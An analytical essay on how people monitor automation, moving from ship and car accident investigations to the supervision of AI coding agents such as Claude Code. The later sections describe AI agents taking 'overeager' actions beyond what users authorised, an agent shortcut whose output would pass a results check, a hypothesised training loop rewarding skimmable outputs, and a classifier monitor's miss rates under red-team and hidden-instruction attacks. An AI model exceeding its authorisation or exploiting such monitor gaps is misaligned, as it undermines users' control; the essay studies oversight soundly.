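At noon on June 9, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the following evening, it ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

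The ship's autopilot used GPS positions to follow a programmed route. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read those marks. The company's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The autopilot therefore treated the receiver's estimated positions as real ones, and the map on the main console kept showing the ship on its route.

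The NTSB wrote that the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, although its own log times give about 33 and a half. A 17-mile error over that time is an average drift of about half a mile an hour. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio signals from land. Near Bermuda, the officers expected the two systems to agree to within half a mile to a mile, so a comparison in the first hour or two might have looked normal. But if the drift was steady, the systems differed by about 12 miles after a day, and a single comparison then would have exposed the fault.

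### Poor warnings and missed checks

| Possible warning | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|
| Sound from the GPS receiver | It lasted one second, in the chart room behind the main console |
| "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's screen | The letters were small, and the officers overlooked them |
| Position alarm on the autopilot | It compared two estimates based on the same heading and speed |
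| Hourly positions on the chart | The officers copied them from the GPS |
| Loran-C | The officers did not properly compare it with the GPS |
| Depth alarm | Nobody had changed it from its harbour setting of zero |
| Buoys | One officer misidentified a buoy, and another never saw the next one |

The first and third rows describe faults in the equipment. An officer watching the main console was unlikely to hear the receiver, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The NTSB concluded that such an alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda.

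The position alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two positions agreed almost perfectly. Earlier GPS problems had made the map jump and usually set off the alarm, so the officers had some reason to expect that any new problem would do the same. The NTSB called this reliance on a backup warning instead of the main indicator a "primary/backup inversion", a term from Wiener and Curry.

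The other rows involve monitoring. The officers plotted a position every hour, so they read coordinates from the GPS receiver about 30 times while it also displayed "SOL" (no valid satellite position) and "DR" (dead reckoning). They knew what the letters meant but seem to have copied the numbers without noticing anything else, much as Bainbridge had warned people keeping a log might do. Plotting these positions also checked the GPS only against its own readings.

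The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of its GPS position. Assuming a steady drift, Loran-C should have shown the ship more than 14 miles west-southwest of the GPS position. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C was malfunctioning, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the systems.

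At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target that happened to appear where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye. He told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy but didn't mention that he hadn't seen it.

The second officer, who took the next watch, had less excuse. Soon after 8:30 p.m., lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights, and he did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but he told the captain he had when asked, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When a lookout later reported blue and white water directly ahead, he again did nothing. If he had switched the radar from its 6-mile to its 12-mile range, he would have seen Nantucket. A properly set depth alarm might also have warned him as much as 40 minutes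 before the grounding.

The officers seem to have monitored too little, even leaving aside the outcome. Comparing the two receivers would have taken perhaps a minute, and the officers already went to the chart room every hour. The sea was calm, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Even if the GPS very rarely failed, protecting 1,509 people justified spending a minute an hour on the check.

The cruise line had not required this comparison. Its instructions told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but not how. The company trained them on the job, with no exam to test whether they understood the system. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the officers' over-reliance on automation, inadequate training, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. A proper alarm or one careful comparison on the second day could have prevented the grounding,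 so blaming only the officers or only the equipment would overlook a remedy.

### A test car in Tempe

Investigators had to work out from testimony and logs what the officers on the *Royal Majesty* had looked at, but in a later road accident, a camera inside the vehicle recorded where its operator was looking. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and the operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

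The operator was looking down towards her phone for an extended period, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late to prevent it.

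In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency.

The evidence of poor monitoring is stronger here than on the ship, because the video shows where the operator was looking before anything went wrong. She also did no useful work while looking away, since her job was to watch the road. But Uber made it easier for her to neglect this. As Fortune reported, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. A second person might have noticed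 the pedestrian, or at least noticed that the operator was on her phone. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the operator misused the automation after Uber had abused it.

### Two crashes with hands-free driving

The NTSB reached a similar finding about privately owned cars in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road.

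In the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver had been following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the stationary car would have been in view for about 12 seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds according to one passage of the NTSB report, and for about one second according to another. Neither he nor the car braked.

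In the 30 seconds before the crash, BlueCruise warned the driver twice to look at the road. During the final five seconds, it classified him as attentive. Its camera system issued a warning only after a driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore avoid every warning while looking at the road only 4% of the time.

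The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to over-reliance on the automation. The distraction is well documented, but the explanation is less certain. The NTSB defines over-reliance partly as using automation "without properly monitoring it", so any driver who looks at a screen for too long with BlueCruise on meets the definition. Drivers also look at navigation screens when they steer by hand. To show that the automation made this driver look away more, investigators would need to know how much he looked at the screen without it, but the camera system stored data only while BlueCruise was on.

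The NTSB also cited evidence that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. But he may not have known that, above 65 mph, the car's cruise control would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had only ever detected as stationary. This limitation mattered here, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention it.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, gives weaker evidence about over-reliance because the driver was well over the legal alcohol limit, going about 27 mph above the speed limit and probably using a phone. She apparently held the phone between her face and the road, so the camera system recorded her as looking ahead.

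### How often people blame complacency

Complacency was a category in aviation incident reporting by the 1970s. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Anyone applying this definition has to judge a person's state of mind, usually from a short written account.

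In 1981, Wiener reported a survey of 100 airline captains, more than half of whom considered complacency a leading factor in accidents. In 1999, Funk and colleagues ranked complacency among the top five problems associated with cockpit automation. These results show that experienced people took complacency seriously, but they don't measure how often it occurs. The captains were giving opinions, probably influenced by accident reports they had read, and a high rank doesn't indicate how many flights had the problem.

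Counts of incidents can also be partly circular. In 1994, Mosier, Skitka and Korte examined incident reports in which over-reliance on automation was suspected, and found a probable lapse of vigilance in 77% of them. A high figure is to be expected, because a lapse of vigilance is one of the main reasons to suspect over-reliance.

### Whether complacency explains an accident

In papers from 2002 and 2004, Dekker, Hollnagel and Woods criticised terms such as complacency as "folk models". They argued that an investigator who attributes a missed fault to the crew's complacency has usually just renamed the missed fault. No evidence could count against such an explanation, because any crew that misses something is judged complacent for having missed it. The label can also end the investigation before anyone asks why the warning was so easy to miss.

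Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each of these separately from performance, through behaviour, physiological signals or people's own ratings. A theory that uses them can then make predictions that evidence could disprove.

The same defence works for complacency only when researchers measure monitoring separately, as they did by recording air traffic controllers' eye movements. Predictions about complacency can also fail, as Thackray and Touchstone's did. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean the idea can never be tested.

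Critics of the label "complacency" are right that in many accident reports the only evidence of poor monitoring is that somebody missed something, and that the label adds little even when the evidence is good. Saying that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked the GPS against positions copied from the GPS suggests a specific new procedure and a way to find out whether other ships need it, while calling them complacent suggests telling officers to be more careful. In Tempe, the video shows that the operator was not monitoring, but calling her complacent does not explain why she picked up the phone or why nobody at Uber stopped her.

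### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

Investigators look for warning signs after an accident, when they know which ones mattered. The people involved had to pick those signs out from many that meant nothing. Knowing how often lookouts had reported strange lights on voyages that ended safely would help investigators judge how the second officer should have reacted to the red lights.

Investigators can reduce this problem by asking what rules applied beforehand and what the person knew. The NTSB partly did this. It criticised the second officer for not reporting the missing buoy, even though the captain's standing orders required him to. But it did not blame him for failing to answer a fishing boat that radioed a cruise ship almost two hours before the grounding. The fishermen gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed his ship was, and their call did not sound urgent.

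Investigators rarely see delegation that does no harm. The *Royal Majesty* had sailed for three years with GPS as its usual source of positions. Its officers may also have seldom cross-checked the GPS on those voyages, but they reached port safely, so nobody asked how they had monitored it.

Investigators cannot measure the risk of over-reliance from accidents alone. Suppose ships make 10,000 voyages, the GPS silently fails on one voyage in 1,000, and every failure causes a grounding unless the officers compare the GPS with another system. On average, one ship will run aground if 10% of crews never make the comparison, and nine will if 90% never do. Either way, investigators will find that every grounded crew had skipped the check, although 999 out of 1,000 voyages without it ended safely. They could learn from the accidents that the check works, but not how many crews skip it or how dangerous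 skipping it is.

The same limitation applies to statements that complacency contributed to a certain share of accidents. Determining whether failing to cross-check instruments raises the risk requires comparing crews in accidents with crews on similar voyages that ended safely. If 80% of crews in both groups did not cross-check, the accident figure is no evidence that skipping the check raises the risk.

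The NTSB concluded that federal data on serious crashes involving partial automation are probably incomplete. US regulators require carmakers to report certain such crashes if the automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds. Ford reported 35 between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, but it learned of the San Antonio crash only about two weeks afterwards, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum. Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how far people drove with BlueCruise on, and judging whether the rate is high requires comparing it with manual driving on the same kinds of road.

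## Records of how people supervise cars and AI agents

Unlike accident investigations, records of ordinary driving include drivers who looked away and got home safely. Companies that run AI agents can draw on records of millions of interactions. Such records show how often people looked, approved or stepped in, but seldom which failures they overlooked.

### How drivers change with practice

Drivers get distracted even when they steer by hand, so data on distraction in partially automated cars is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* ("Level 2" is the industry's term for partial automation) cites an analysis of everyday journeys that found visible distractions in 52% of ordinary driving. If drivers were distracted 60% of the time with automation on, that would be only eight percentage points above the baseline.

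Automation seems to add some distraction. The same paper cites five studies in which drivers were more likely to do other things when automation was on, and another in which they did those things more efficiently. Some of the difference may arise because drivers use automation mainly on easy stretches of road, where they would have been more distracted anyway. But an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving.

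There is some evidence that drivers engage more in other activities as they get used to Level 2 automation. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites research that found this increase in both objective measurements and drivers' own reports. The drivers also said that they trusted the automation more and focused more on the road. Greater focus seems hard to reconcile with the increase in other activities, unless the drivers meant that they watched the traffic more closely when they weren't busy with something else.

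How much drivers relax may depend on how often the car makes mistakes. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners described becoming complacent over time with Autopilot, which is meant mainly for highways. They worked on laptops and took their eyes off the road for long stretches, in one case for 44 miles. The interviews gave no evidence of this complacency with FSD Beta, which also drives on other roads and so has to handle junctions and turns.

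The square-root formula predicts this kind of contrast, since a driver should look more often at a system that fails more often. But it doesn't justify going 40 minutes without looking, because a stationary car on a highway may be in view for only a few seconds.

Drivers' questionnaire answers are more reassuring. In the survey for *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, they said they monitored the car most of the time and rarely texted or watched videos, although they reported more of some secondary activities with automation on. Drivers know they are supposed to watch the road, so their answers are weaker evidence than recordings of their eye movements.

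### Cars that monitor the driver

Many partially automated cars check whether the driver is paying attention. Nordhoff interviewed 103 Tesla users about why the automation switches off, and one reason they gave was that the car had detected that the driver wasn't paying enough attention. This reason came up 19 times, compared with 138 times for drivers switching the automation off because they expected it to fail. The counts come from searching the transcripts for related words close together, so they measure how much people talked about each reason, not how often it happened on the road. The interviewees came from online forums and communities, and 30% were engineers, so they may have known the system's limits better than most owners.

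Switching the automation off gives an inattentive driver a reason to look up, but it returns control to someone who has just been judged unready to drive. It can also teach drivers to pass the monitor's checks instead of watching the road. Nordhoff cites research on Tesla users who faked attentiveness, and the driver in the San Antonio crash avoided further warnings while barely looking ahead.

A fall in the number of warnings does not show that a stricter monitor works. Drivers may be looking at the road more, or they may have learned how little they can look at it without getting a warning. To tell which, researchers would need a separate record of where drivers looked, in the same cars with the monitor on and off.

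### Approving less and interrupting more

Software developers who use AI agents also decide how closely to watch them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action, but users could let it run without any manual approval, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve.

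People with fewer than 50 past sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The rise in auto-approval could mean that people become less vigilant as they get used to the agent. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each action and intervene only when something needs redirecting. On this view, effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

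The interruptions show that experienced users in general have not stopped watching, but they are weaker evidence that these users watch well. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. This probably does not explain the whole rise. If it did, and turns were spread evenly over sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others.

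Anthropic also counted interruptions per turn, not per action. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users interrupt slightly less often per action. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users corrected the agent or gave it information in about 3% of turns.

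The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the rise in interruptions was small. Even experienced users don't interrupt about 91% of turns. This doesn't show neglect, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and most may need no correction. An average can also combine people who watch every turn with people who never look.

The comparison also does not follow the same people as they gain experience. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured auto-approve from the start.

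Figures from Anthropic's own staff are similarly ambiguous. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users may have intervened less because a better agent needs less correcting, but they would also have done so if they were paying less attention.

To tell whether users became less vigilant or changed their strategy, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions occurred at each level of experience and what share of them users stopped, which interruption counts don't show.

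The change of strategy makes most sense when an action can be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions that someone checking afterwards could not undo. Some of the actions examined may have been simulated, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

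An agent can also reduce the need for watching by stopping when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. A user who waits for these questions is relying on the agent to flag problems, and will miss any error it makes without stopping to ask.

### What a 97% approval rate means

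Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic interprets this high rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which two are harmful and 28 are harmless but unwanted. A user who reads everything and rejects all 30 approves 97%, and so does a user who approves both harmful requests and rejects 30 harmless ones at random. When almost every request is harmless, careful and careless users will have nearly the same approval rate.

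Anthropic contrasts the 3% of requests that users reject with the 39% of the agent's proposed plans that they reject. The higher rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't necessarily mean they read them more closely than requests, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject it over any of them. If each decision independently had a 3% chance of being unacceptable, users who read plans and requests equally closely would reject about 39% of plans that contained 16 decisions.

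A change in the approval rate over time is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a rate of 93%, so the share of rejected requests seems to have more than halved since then. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the number of dangerous requests was known. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a normal request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Most of the testers evidently approved requests without due care.

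Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest answered the most requests.

Real users may do better than the testers, who were working on somebody else's project in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, or they may do worse, because the testers knew someone was evaluating them.

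### Handing the review to a second machine

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address users' careless approval of an agent's actions. A second AI system, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans starting August 14, 2026.

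The user has then delegated both the coding and the monitoring of it. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system stops working applies to the classifier too. But the classifier has one clear advantage over an ordinary alarm, because it checks actions before they do any harm.

According to the earlier account, the classifier skips edits inside the project and actions that only read information. It checks the rest in two stages. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real "overeager" actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Overeager actions are those that go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed failures in exchange for fewer interruptions, as an operator does by checking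 less often.

Anthropic says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but its announcement gives a figure for manual review in only two of the tests.

| Test | Manual review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked in the experiment with testers | 13.6% | 89% |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm the user had not asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Real overeager actions blocked (52 cases, earlier version) | – | 83% |
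| Artificial attacks blocked, after improvements | – | 93% |

The experiment with testers is the strongest evidence for auto mode, because the testers and auto mode reviewed the same commands. It also shows that a person like these testers would add little as a second check. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the gap suggests that testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, much as two pilots tend to watch the same display.

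The comparison of real sessions is less reliable. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, on accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic does not give the rate at which sessions were flagged in each mode, and a difference between those rates could reverse the result. For example, if the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions (invented rates), serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto-mode sessions, the opposite of what the percentages suggest.

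Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. The figures exclude harmful sessions that nobody flagged, so they do not measure how many harmful actions either kind of review missed.

Outside organisations ran two of the other tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised artificial attacks, and auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved the classifier and 7% afterwards. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in content the agent reads could hijack it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average with permission checks off and no additional safeguards, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance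 than of the review's effectiveness.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers feel comfortable leaving it running, which is a reason to want independent versions of the experiment with testers. But Anthropic is frank about auto mode's weaknesses in its earlier account, calling it "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

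Whether careful review is worth the effort depends on the stakes. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day and takes ten seconds to read each one properly, or about 33 minutes a day. Suppose also that one request in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and that careful reading catches 95% of these while auto mode catches 89%. Careful reading would then prevent one more harmful action than auto mode for every 460 hours or so spent on it. This is a poor use of time if the harm is a day's lost work, but not if it is the deletion of a company's only copy of its customer records.

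As with the dosing program, checking only selected cases would take far less time. Similarly, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

When harm builds up until someone notices it, the square-root formula implies that adding a reviewer that removes 89% of failures would justify checking about a third as often.

### What it takes to check an agent's work

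A permission request concerns one action, but an agent can do a job wrongly even if each action it takes is permissible. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The report divides oversight into auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent before it starts.

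In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the agent's final figures fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of its output. The researchers found the error when they audited the agent's steps.

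This error was unlikely to do harm the first time, because the numbers were nearly right. But the same method would give wrong results whenever the chosen fly was unusual. Until that happens, someone who checks only the results will come to believe that the agent is reliable.

But auditing every step takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked together to answer which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a user would need almost half an hour to read the record, and might have found the answer sooner with a list of the birthplaces and a map.

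Monitoring can be much quicker if the user knows what to look for. A researcher whom the report calls Ryo checked another task, an analysis of how flies walk, with a simple graph of the front-left and front-right legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. An expert can see this at a glance, without reading the agent's record.

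The graph would not reveal every error. Two programming languages used in the work number list items differently, one starting from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible, so checking the graph more often would not reveal the mistake.

The laboratory's team also disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. An agent given a short instruction had to choose more of the method itself and did slightly worse in one small trial. A detailed instruction took researchers effort to write, used more computing, and could make the task too easy to count as a test of the agent. For ordinary users, giving detailed instructions therefore moves some of the work of supervision to before the agent starts, which uses some of the capacity that delegation was meant to free.

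These cases show how errors escape particular checks, but not how often. They come from a team whose job was to find agents' mistakes, and who examined completed runs instead of watching agents continuously. Ryo's graph is therefore a cue that could help with live monitoring, but his case doesn't test whether it does. Passi and Singh conclude that agent builders should make such cues easy to see, and that employers should give supervisors enough time, expertise and authority to act on them.

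### Whether supervision wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent. The newer one is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiments.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument involves two processes that work at different speeds. A person who approves one request after another tires within a day and stops reading, while a person who rarely does the underlying work loses, over months, the skill needed to judge it. Anthropic's experiment with testers fits the faster process but provides no evidence about the slower one. For the slower process, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on AI use in general, including an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.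 This supports their claim only indirectly, because writing an essay with a model is different from supervising an agent.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals rewards agents for producing it, and later users have even less reason to read closely. Each step is plausible, but the paper does not show that the whole loop has occurred in any agent on the market.

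They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence that people do adjust, but it can't show that they adjust enough.

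Mitchell and colleagues want companies to measure the quality of oversight. A company could record whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or disagree with the agent less over time. Both patterns could indicate fading attention, but a skilled reviewer also gets faster, and a better agent gives less cause for disagreement. They also propose planting errors, which avoids this problem. They warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees' performance.

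Like Anthropic, they don't want people to approve everything. They propose letting an agent act freely within set limits, automating checks that need no human judgement, and reviewing related changes in batches. For reviewers, they recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also want reviewers who don't benefit from approval. That would change how people use coding agents, since the developer who approves a command is usually the one who wants the job finished.

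All of this takes time away from other work, and the paper doesn't estimate how much. Regularly working without AI resembles the periods of manual control that experimenters have tried in flight simulations, where the gains in monitoring did not reliably last once the automation came back on.

### What users do with the time

Supervising less is only worthwhile if people use the freed time well, and the records have the least evidence on this point. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode at companies with Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to review. But people who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive. If they shipped 20% more before they switched, auto mode would account for an increase of only about 4%. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality or how long colleagues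 spend reviewing them.

*AI Agent Autonomy*, a report by the analytics company Jellyfish on its customers' use of Claude Code, found that human involvement was low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of short ones. This difference is partly due to how Jellyfish defines a turn. A turn ends when the user next enters something, so it can become long only if the user enters nothing during that time.

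The longest 0.1% of turns also produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as short turns did. But they generally lasted more than an hour, while the median session lasted one minute, so the agents probably produced fewer commits per minute in the long turns. Agents spent some of that time waiting. One ran for over three hours because an automated build and test process had not finished. The lower rate hardly matters to the developer if the agent needs no attention in the meantime.

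Long turns with little human involvement added about 11,800 lines of code on average, while long turns with a lot of involvement added about 1,000. Jellyfish does not claim that leaving agents alone makes them more productive. People may get involved because a task is difficult or because the agent has gone wrong, and an unsupervised agent can write thousands of lines that nobody needs.

Anthropic has found that people spend an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code, but this figure does not separate time spent reading the agent's work from time spent writing instructions or waiting. Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work. Their answers can suggest what people do with freed time, but they come from employees of the company that makes the tool.

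Some developers run several agents at once, so while one agent works, their other task is supervising the rest. Neither Anthropic's figures on turns nor those from Jellyfish show how many agents a person was supervising at a time. The figures therefore look the same whether a developer leaves one agent alone to correct three others or to take a break.
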